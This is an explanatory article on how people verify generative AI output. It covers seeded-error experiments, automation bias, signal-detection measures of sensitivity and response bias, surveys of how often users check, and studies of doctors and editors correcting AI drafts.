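# Which verification habits help people catch AI mistakes

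## What counts as catching an AI mistake, and how is it measured?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, summarise documents and write computer programs, but some of their output is wrong. They may cite a court case that never happened, give a drug dose that is off by a factor of ten, or write a function that crashes on an empty list. Wrong outputs tend to read as smoothly as right ones, so users have to tell them apart, and people who use the same system differ a good deal in how well they do this. Researchers in computing, psychology, medicine and law study why. Part of this research is about verification habits, which are the things a person regularly does to check whether an AI output is right before using it.

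Four habits are concrete enough to test. In independent re-derivation, a person works out the answer before seeing the AI's version, or without seeing it at all. In adversarial re-prompting, the person challenges the AI's answer in a follow-up message to see whether it holds. Programmers write tests that run the AI's code on inputs whose correct results they already know. Readers open the sources behind a claim and sometimes also check what other sources say, which is known as lateral reading.

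### Detection, correction and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a person recognises as wrong. A student who meets 20 wrong answers and spots 12 of them has a detection rate of 60%. Accepting any of the other eight is overreliance. Rejecting or flagging a correct output is a false alarm. False alarms waste time, and a lawyer who doubts every sentence of an AI-drafted brief could have written it faster alone.

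People can notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated instructional videos and then saw an AI judge's ratings, some of which the researchers had secretly falsified. The participants often recognised a false rating without revising their own, so counting only revisions would have missed much of what they noticed.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divide the process further. They separate whether a user doubts an answer, tries to verify it, succeeds in doing so, and relies on it in the end. For example, a traveller might doubt a chatbot's account of an airline's refund rules, look them up, misread the page and book anyway, and so rely on a wrong answer despite having checked it. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance,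 but few measured doubt or checking. This is a problem for studying habits, because a low detection rate can come from people who never check or from people who check badly.

### Automation bias

Much of the early research on people deferring to machines came from aviation. The industry blamed many accidents on human error and responded by having computers take over fuel-efficient routing, navigation and fault detection. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how this affected pilots. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and described the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself.

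Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly 88.7% of the time, against 83.7% for students without it. On six of those events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid responded correctly only 65% of the time, against 97% for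 those without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.9 of these instructions on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

So the aid improved performance overall but worsened it when the aid failed. Averages can easily hide this, as they did in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that people with one form of AI assistance corrected fewer AI errors, though their overall accuracy was nearly unchanged.

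The term has since spread beyond aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies the same two errors to clinicians who follow bad AI advice or fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. A chatbot summary that omits a drug's side effect can lead to an omission error, and one that gives the wrong dose can lead to a commission error.

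### The seeded-error experiment

In ordinary use, nobody knows how many wrong answers a person has accepted, because nobody noticed them. Researchers get around this by planting mistakes, called seeded errors, and most of the stronger evidence on detection depends on them.

Researchers start with tasks whose answers can be checked. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used three: ranking survival equipment, summarising an article and planning a trip. Participants could check the chatbot's claims using common sense in one task, the text at hand in another and a web search in the third. Researchers then write errors that a real system might make, such as invented or outdated facts, and insert them at fixed places in the AI's replies. The rest of the replies stay correct, so researchers can also count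 false alarms. Participants do the tasks, usually under a time limit, without knowing where the errors are. To score the results, Liu and colleagues looked at whether the false information had influenced each of their 77 participants' final answers. Other researchers ask people to mark whatever they think is wrong.

Researchers have to make sure the errors are a fair test. Dong and colleagues altered 34 ratings, each by at least two points on a five-point scale, then excluded eight because expert opinion was unclear or the video alone wasn't enough to judge them. They compared the remaining 26 with 80 ratings that the AI had got right. Experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones.

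The main advantage of a seeded-error experiment is control. Two people who use a chatbot in their own jobs meet different errors, and one may catch more simply because hers were easier to spot. In a seeded-error experiment, everyone can face the same errors, and the researcher knows the correct answers. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, such as whether participants see the AI's answer before or after writing their own.

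The method's results depend heavily on which errors the researcher chooses to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how this mix compares with the mistakes in real papers. All seven errors that every AI reviewer missed were deletions of information, so a set with more deletions would have produced lower scores. Human reviewers may not share that weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements. Screening planted errors for fairness also removes ambiguous cases, which are probably the ones people find hardest at work.

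Participants may also suspect that they are being tested. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its ratings, but not that errors had been planted. Someone who has just heard that warning in a study about AI has more reason to look for mistakes than someone doing routine work.

### Two users and 200 answers

Suppose two users each receive the same 200 AI answers, 20 of which are wrong. User A flags 15 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. User B flags 5 of the wrong answers and 1 of the right ones.

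| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Right answers flagged (of 180) | 9 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 92% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Criterion, c | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Overall accuracy is the share of answers that a user classified correctly. A classified 186 of 200 correctly and B classified 184, so their accuracy is almost equal even though A caught three times as many errors. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, and a user who flagged nothing would still score 90%.

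The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for studying how people oversee AI. In this theory, every answer gives the reader a weak or strong impression that it is wrong. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from right and wrong answers overlap. The reader sets a threshold and flags any answer whose impression is above it.

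Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It describes how well the person can tell wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and it describes how much suspicion the person needs before flagging. A low c means a greater willingness to flag. With H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

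d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64. For user A, d′ is 0.67 + 1.64, or about 2.3, and c is −½ × (0.67 − 1.64), or about 0.5. For user B, z(0.25) is −0.67 and z(0.0056) is −2.54, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 1.6.

Users A and B differ mainly in their willingness to flag. If B kept the same sensitivity but adopted A's threshold, B's detection rate would rise from 25% to about 67%, with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. If B instead gained A's sensitivity but kept the old threshold, detection would reach only about 33%. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had a detection rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which correspond to a threshold (c) of about 0.7 and a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They were nearly as willing to object as user A but much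 less able to tell a false rating from a sound one.

B's reluctance could be reasonable. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best threshold depends on the value of each possible outcome. When one answer in ten is wrong, the best threshold satisfies c × d′ = ln(9 × harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed error). A's threshold is ideal if a missed error does about three times as much harm as a false alarm. B's is ideal if a false alarm does a little more than twice as much harm as a missed error, which might be true for dinner recipes but seems unlikely for court filings.

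A verification habit can raise the detection rate in two ways. One that turns up new evidence, such as a failed test, can raise sensitivity (d′). One that only makes people warier lowers the response bias measure (c), so false alarms rise along with detections. A study has to count false alarms to tell these two effects apart. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, only one lists sensitivity and response bias among its outcomes.

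d′ is unstable when counts are small. B's d′ is based on one false alarm, and a second would lower it to 1.6. With no false alarms, the formula would give infinity. Researchers avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, the correction used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). That would put B's d′ at about 2.1. Studies can also use the labels in opposite ways. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses "hit" for following correct advice and "false alarm" for following incorrect advice, so a low c there means that people readily accept the AI's recommendations.

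### When errors are rare

Seeded-error experiments usually contain many errors, because planting an error in only one of every thousand answers would require an enormous number of participants. Dong and colleagues altered more than a quarter of the ratings their experts saw. Work on medical images suggests that such frequent errors inflate detection rates.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways. For example, everyone in the laboratory knew that no patient's care was at stake. Caruso, Fox and colleagues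 (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same effect in more tightly controlled experiments, pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations), with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to show bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label data.

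Rarity pushes people from user A's position towards user B's. None of these studies had people read AI-written text, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every item whether they had been right, feedback that chatbot users seldom get. Still, a laboratory detection rate is not a safe estimate of what people catch on an ordinary working day. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more reliable, because both groups face the same number of errors.

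### Three kinds of evidence that a habit works

The easiest way to study a habit is to ask people about it, as the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) does. Self-reports are useful for learning people's reasons and the range of things they do. They are weak evidence that any of those things work, because respondents cannot count the errors they missed and may remember checking more often than they did. Confidence is also a poor guide. In Skitka's flight experiment, the students who believed most strongly that the aid made them more accurate tended to make more omission and commission errors.

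Activity logs record what people do, so researchers don't have to rely on what participants remember. Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting, and found that participants who pasted whole sections of the chatbot's text tended to accept more of its planted misinformation. But a correlation between checking and catching mistakes may not mean that the checking helped. Skilled or motivated people may do more of both, in which case teaching everyone else to check would achieve little. People may also check because they already suspect a mistake. A pharmacist may open the reference book because a dose looked odd to her, and the log will still show a check followed by a catch.

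Researchers can randomly assign people to use a habit or not, so that skill and motivation are about equal across the groups, and then compare detection rates. But they usually assign an instruction to use the habit, which people may not follow. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three kinds of training. Students told that they could verify the aid's instructions averaged 3.8 commission errors out of a possible six. Those told that they must verify averaged 3.3, which was not a reliable improvement. Only training that also explained omission and commission errors clearly lowered the average, to 2.6, but it did not reduce omission errors.

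The gauges and map were always right, so a student who checked them and acted on what they showed would have avoided every commission error. Ordering students to verify did not ensure that they did this. An experiment on a verification habit therefore has to record whether people carried it out, as well as how many errors they caught.

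## How often do people check AI output, and what makes them stop?

Outside experiments, people mostly decide for themselves whether to check AI output. In surveys, most say they check at least some of the time. How often they actually check is harder to establish, because the surveys asked different questions and the largest set of behavioural records covers only what people type into a chatbot.

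### What people say they do

Researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

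That 75% covers quite different habits. Only 13% of people said they always checked, and another 28% wrote some version of "yes" without saying how often. Even "always" could have exceptions, as with the respondent who wrote "I always check if I'm not sure", then added that they might not bother with subjects they knew well.

The most common method was comparing the answer with other sources, which 25% of people mentioned. They usually used a search engine or other websites, though some opened the links the AI had supplied. A few asked a second AI tool the same question or consulted a human expert. Others read the output for tone, grammar and relevance, which would do little to reveal a wrong date or an invented court case. Because the question was open-ended, people may use methods they didn't think to mention, so the 25% is probably an underestimate.

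Several organisations have asked similar questions about work. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 US desk workers who use AI, conducted by the workplace research company Charter. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* (spring 2026) covers more than 1,000 employed US adults. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two international surveys by accounting firms, one by KPMG with the University of Melbourne and one by EY.

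| Publisher of the survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Ad Council | US adults | Check at least sometimes | 75% |
| Charter | US executives | Always or usually fact-check | 81% |
| Charter | Other US desk workers | Always or usually fact-check | 71% |
| Resume Now | Employed US adults | Rarely or only occasionally review output | 35% |
| KPMG and Melbourne | Employees worldwide | Rely on output without verifying its accuracy | 66% |
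| EY | AI users | Regularly verify output | Under 33% |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys probably comes from their wording. Someone who checks contracts but not emails could truthfully say she checks at least sometimes, relies on unverified output, and doesn't verify regularly. "Review" may mean reading a draft through once, while "fact-check" suggests looking something up. The surveys therefore don't give a single figure for how common checking is, but they consistently show that a sizeable minority of users, and perhaps a majority, use some AI output without checking it.

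Charter's results also show why reported checking is a poor stand-in for catching mistakes: a person can check an output, still doubt it and use it anyway. Executives said they fact-checked more than other workers did, but they were 3.3 times as likely to use outputs they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives worry less about losing their jobs over a mistake, but pressure to decide quickly could have the same effect.

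### What people do in a chat

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses records of conversations instead of a survey. Researchers used one of the company's Claude models to mark which of 11 behaviours appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Three of these behaviours involved evaluating the AI's work: checking facts, questioning its reasoning and pointing out missing context.

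In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a computer program or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context.

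One possible reason is that a formatted report or a working app looks finished, so users may treat it that way. Anthropic also suggests that the tasks differ, since someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone writing a legal analysis. The comparison is correlational, so it can't separate the effect of polish from the effect of the type of task.

Users may also check Claude's output outside the chat. A programmer can run the code, and a manager can show the draft to a colleague. This seriously limits what researchers can learn about verification habits from chats alone. Of the four habits introduced earlier, only adversarial re-prompting is sure to leave a trace in the chat, because people mostly work out answers independently, run tests and open sources elsewhere. A 3.7-point fall in visible fact-checking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people checked less overall.

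Anthropic found that users who built on Claude's earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning, and four times as likely to identify missing context, as users who accepted the first reply and moved on. This doesn't show that longer conversations make people more critical, because a long conversation gives users more opportunities to do either, and careful users may write more. The sample also left out very short exchanges, and Anthropic expects that it leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

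A better record would also cover what people do outside the chat. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) proposes an experiment along these lines. Employees would work under varying time pressure on a literature review containing fabricated citations and misleading conclusions, while system logs recorded their checks.

### Suspicion and polish

In the Google and Ad Council survey, 11% of people said they checked when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what they already knew. This saves time, but the researchers warn that users may skip checking outputs whose only errors are hard to spot.

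Suppose a user receives 20 wrong answers and only eight look odd to her. If she checks every odd-looking answer and always reaches the right conclusion, she still catches only eight errors, or 40%. Checking more carefully can't raise that figure, because she never checks the other 12, but it can reduce false alarms by clearing correct answers that also look odd. Someone who checks only when suspicious may therefore feel that the habit works well, because every check either confirms an error or settles a doubt.

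An online survey by Ryser and colleagues gives some idea of what makes people suspicious of AI output. It covered 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. About two thirds of the AI users said they had come across hallucinations, meaning false output that sounds plausible. Of these, 58% said they recognised the problem mainly by the poor quality of the content. People can only report the hallucinations they noticed, so the answers leave out any that went unnoticed in a well-organised, fluent reply. One participant said they hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out having been affected.

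Polished but faulty work also reaches people who never used the AI. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US employees in September 2025. About 40% said they had received "workslop", AI-generated material that looks good but doesn't do its job, in the previous month. A slide deck might look fine until a colleague realises that half the information is wrong. The sender saves time but leaves the checking to the recipient, who may not know that an AI wrote the slides.

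### Stakes and accountability

People check more when a mistake would matter. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* mentioned work going to clients, company rules requiring checks and the embarrassment of sharing something false. A common reason for not checking was that they used AI for entertainment or other unimportant things. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 11% of participants described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted the AI completely when a wrong answer was acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

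Deciding whether to check an answer based on the stakes is sensible as long as people can judge the stakes correctly beforehand, and sometimes they can't. A person who casually asks whether two medicines can be taken together may not realise the question is important until she learns the answer was wrong.

Accountability can make people check AI output very thoroughly. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software engineers described verifying and justifying AI-generated work because they would have to answer for it. One said AI had made the job harder because they could produce more but still had to read the result line by line. In 1985, the cognitive engineer David Woods described the underlying problem, which is that automation takes over much of the practical control of a task while the person stays responsible for the outcome.

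### Confidence and past success

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied how confidence relates to the effort people put into critical thinking. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work and reported whether they had thought critically about each task and how much effort this took. Critical thinking here included verifying information, but also fitting the AI's response into the worker's own work and keeping the task on course.

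Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The researchers controlled for differences between tasks and users, but the results are still correlations between self-reports. Confident people may just be more likely to describe themselves as critical thinkers. The researchers also didn't count errors, so the study doesn't show whether workers who reported more thinking caught more mistakes.

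The link with self-confidence may exist because people who can do a task themselves are better able to check the AI's work. An accountant who could have prepared a tax calculation herself knows roughly what the answer should be and where such calculations go wrong. Someone who has never prepared one has little to compare the AI's version with, and may feel she has no choice but to trust it.

Confidence in the AI often grows with use. Some people in the Google and Ad Council survey said they had checked at first and stopped once the answers kept turning out well. Others trusted the AI because they believed it had access to the whole internet, though it could still misread or invent something. Encountering errors doesn't always lower people's confidence. When Ryser and colleagues asked participants how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it hadn't changed, 20% reported a small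 loss and 31% a significant one. The caution that follows a visible failure can also fade.

An AI's past success is a reasonable guide to how often it is right, but not to which answer will be wrong. Past success also makes checking dull. If one answer in 100 is wrong, someone who checks five answers every working day will find an error about once a month, and the other 99 checks will seem to have achieved nothing. As AI systems improve, the gaps between errors get longer. The Google and Ad Council researchers note that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler, though they don't predict in which direction. Their figures date from May 2025, when AI systems were considerably weaker than they are now.

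### Time and the verification burden

Many people use AI to save time, and checking its output uses up some of the time saved. One respondent in the Google and Ad Council survey called checking an extra step that got in the way of being quick. Another said that having to check seemed to defeat the purpose of AI and asked how to do it quickly and easily.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the problem in scientific research. An AI can write a literature review or analyse a dataset within moments, but a researcher may need to read the original papers, examine the assumptions or repeat the analysis to find out whether the result is reliable. This takes time even if the output proves sound. Better AI can help with the checking, but it can also produce more material to check and may take researchers into fields where they are less able to judge the results.

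Time pressure can make people check AI output less carefully. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) examines hackathons, events where teams build software against a tight deadline. Some participants preferred to accept AI-written code in small pieces they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Others couldn't reliably judge the code because they didn't know the subject well enough. More time would have helped the first group, but probably not the second.

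Most estimates of how long people spend checking and correcting AI output come from companies with products to sell. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, surveyed workers for its *Work AI Index*. People Matters reports that they said they spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting", which includes giving the AI background information as well as reviewing and correcting its output. They spent 37% of their AI-related time supervising and correcting, and 36% producing work with it. In a survey by the outsourcing company Connext, reported by HR Dive, nearly half of respondents said that when AI output needed correcting, the job took about as long as doing it by hand, and 11% said it took longer.

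In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend determining whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. She points out that people usually know when something they are writing is done, or at least good enough, but when they check something, they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. A lawyer who has confirmed 12 citations in a brief still doesn't know whether the brief misstates one of the cases or omits a more important one.

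Checking has no clear stopping point, so people may stop when they run out of time or patience. Finding an error creates more work, because they then have to correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. When people find nothing wrong, they have no visible progress to show. They presumably weigh these drawbacks against the harm an error might do, and this trade-off can be written as a formula.

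Checking more output may not catch more mistakes, because people get tired. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* discusses a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked mental fatigue from overseeing AI systems to more errors and a greater desire to quit. Workers described a "fog" or a "buzzing" in their heads. If the fatigue causes the errors, someone who tries to check everything with equal care may miss mistakes they would have caught if they had checked fewer things.

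## What do people who catch errors do differently while writing and researching?

Liu and colleagues directly recorded what people do between reading an AI's answer and using it, which surveys and chat records reveal little about. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used a split screen with the task on the left and a GPT-4-based chatbot and a search engine on the right. A browser extension logged what they did, including any pause of more than three seconds. The researchers could then compare participants' behavior with the number of the chatbot's planted mistakes that ended up in their final answers.

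### Planting the errors

Participants had 15 minutes for each task, or for each scenario in the ranking task.

| Task | Planted errors | What counted as overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with arguments to support it | How much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered details | Share of the 11 that appeared in the summary |
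| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong ticket prices | Share of the 20 that appeared in the plan |

Some of the planted errors were large. Experts rank two tanks of oxygen first for survival on the moon and a box of matches last. The chatbot put the oxygen eighth and the matches third, arguing that matches were crucial because oxygen was limited. Errors in the article task were much smaller. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, and the chatbot changed "particulates" to "cells".

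To score a ranking, the researchers measured how far each item was from the experts' position and took the average:

S = (1/N) × Σ |expert's position − participant's position|

Here N is the number of items counted. Each participant ranked one scenario with the chatbot and the other without it, and the difference between the two values of S became the overreliance score. The researchers then rescaled it so that the lowest difference in the group was 0 and the highest was 1:

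overreliance = [(S with AI − S without AI) − lowest difference] ÷ (highest difference − lowest difference)

Suppose someone is off by an average of three places when working alone and five with the chatbot, a difference of two. If the differences in the group range from −1 to 4, that person scores (2 + 1) ÷ 5, or 0.6.

For the other two tasks, the score depends on what people wrote, which isn't quite the same as what they noticed. Someone who happens to leave the sentence about particulates out of a short summary scores as well as someone who spotted the error. A low overreliance score therefore only roughly indicates a high detection rate.

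### Turning clicks into patterns

The researchers merged the raw events into larger actions, so that a string of small mouse movements became one movement. They described each action with 37 numbers covering its type, its timing, the page it happened on, and details such as the length of any pasted text. They then divided each session into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second.

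Next, they trained a neural network called an autoencoder to compress each window into 64 numbers from which it could approximately rebuild the original sequence. Windows with similar behaviour tend to get similar numbers, so a clustering program could group them without anyone specifying which behaviours to look for.

This produced 154 clusters. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose overreliance scores were similar in the data used to build them and in data held back for testing. Of these, 18 had significantly higher or lower overreliance than the rest of the data. The other 36 represented recurring on-screen behaviors with no detectable link to accepting errors. The researchers examined typical sequences from the clusters, compared them with participants' written accounts of their work, and identified five patterns.

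### Five patterns

People who let many errors into their trip plans pasted five or six times in a minute, often copying whole paragraphs and leaving them unedited. Those who let in few errors pasted one to three times and sometimes typed or deleted something right after. The paper lists 32 people with this pattern in its table but 36 in its text. Several other group sizes also differ between the two, so they are best treated as approximate.

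Some participants started by scrolling through the task page and pausing, which the researchers interpreted as careful reading. They did this in both the article and trip tasks, usually within the first 20 seconds, and the pattern never appeared in a cluster with high overreliance. In the article task, short bursts of reading also appeared in clusters with no clear link to overreliance, but stretches of 40 to 50 seconds appeared only in clusters with low overreliance. One of these participants reported having "a rough outline in my mind". Another had imagined being in Copenhagen and exploring the things that interested them.

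In the ranking task, about seven people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot's list for each item they placed, switching three or four times in 10 seconds. About 17 people with low overreliance read the reply and then ranked several items without looking back. One of them had asked about conditions on the moon and how each item could be used, then worked out a ranking from that information. Several people with high overreliance had asked for the finished list.

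The groups also edited the article summary differently. People with high overreliance scrolled quickly to an obvious place, such as the start of a paragraph or the text box, and copied or pasted a long passage. Those with low overreliance clicked on particular words, typed, deleted and moved on to the next spot. Some wrote most of the summary themselves and borrowed a few of the chatbot's sentences. One person with high overreliance checked the chatbot's summary but described this as "a rough review" that found it "basically consistent with the article". Someone checking that way could easily miss a wrong word, such as "cells" in place of "particulates".

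In the last pattern, nine people seemed to doubt the chatbot's ranking but still ended up with high overreliance. They paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a follow-up question. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to packing matches. Another participant explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". People in this group tried to verify the answer by asking the system that had produced it.

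### How much weight the patterns can bear

Liu and colleagues instructed the chatbot to defend its false answers, so no follow-up question could have got it to admit a mistake. Participants also couldn't look things up during the ranking task, so they had only their own knowledge to weigh against a fluent argument. The nine hesitant people show that someone can notice a problem and still give in, but not that challenging an AI is a bad habit in general.

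The experiment also encouraged people to depend on the chatbot. The researchers made the task hard enough that participants would need its help to finish in time, told them to use it, and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously. Someone who pasted a paragraph with two minutes left may have done so to finish in time, and might have edited it at home.

Pasting is linked to overreliance partly because of how overreliance is scored. Someone who pastes a paragraph keeps all its errors, while someone who writes from memory will leave some out by accident. Pasting less might therefore lower a person's overreliance score without making them better at recognising mistakes. Reading the task first is more interesting because it happens before there is an AI answer to copy, although careful or knowledgeable people may simply be more likely to do it.

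Some of the groups are also very small. Because the windows overlap, one person can contribute dozens of nearly identical sequences, so a cluster may look better supported than it is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour. One participant they quote as an example of high overreliance in the ranking task also appears as an example of low overreliance in the article task, so at least some of the difference seems to depend on the task and not just the person.

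None of the five patterns consists of opening a search engine to check a fact, although the trip task was designed around that behavior. People may have searched too rarely, or in too many different ways, for the clustering to detect it as a pattern.

### Editing AI drafts at work

Doctors increasingly start from an AI draft when they answer patients' messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

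In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Many of the doctors who missed an error edited the draft. At least 65% missed each error, but Medical Economics reports that only 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. So for each faulty draft, at least one doctor in five changed something else and left the error in. A log of edits would make these doctors look careful. Liu and colleagues' fourth pattern has the same problem, since someone can edit the wording of a sentence precisely without asking whether it is true.

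The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes came from the drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes that comparison for notes given to patients leaving hospital. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions. When six doctors wrote the same notes by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft, so many of these omissions were probably unimportant. The audit also found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from that draft, five removed it and the least experienced left it in.

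Doctors in ordinary practice can also ignore a draft, so the simulation's results may not carry over to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. They may have discarded many of the faulty drafts, or just the unhelpful ones. But the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation may have been more alert than usual, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error.

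### Why errors in fluent text are hard to see

False statements are harder to spot than misspelled words because they can be grammatical, relevant and clear. To find one, the reader has to compare it with something outside the text, such as the original article or a patient's symptoms. Omissions are harder still. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that the reader has to recognise that something is missing, and the text may give no hint of it.

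People also seem to make fewer changes to readable text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers asked authors to edit scientific abstracts without telling them whether a person or an AI had written them. The authors changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones, mainly because of features of the text such as readability, not the authors' beliefs about AI. Authors with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more. The researchers measured editing, not error detection, and some of the unedited sentences presumably needed no changes.

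In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which editors always had the evidence in front of them. Thirty beginners wrote audio descriptions, which tell blind and low-vision viewers what is happening in a video. They sometimes started from scratch and sometimes from an AI draft that was either rough or fairly good. They took about 14 minutes with the good drafts and 31 with the rough ones, and kept 93% of the AI's work in the good drafts.

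The editors kept some errors from the drafts. A draft for an origami video included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. For a neuroscience video, only two of 15 revised a description that placed a circle around the wrong part of a neuron. Participants did correct a description of a horizontal fold as diagonal, perhaps because the shape of the paper made that error easier to see. The editors could have replayed the video at any point, but a plausible instruction gave them little reason to suspect the detail that was wrong.

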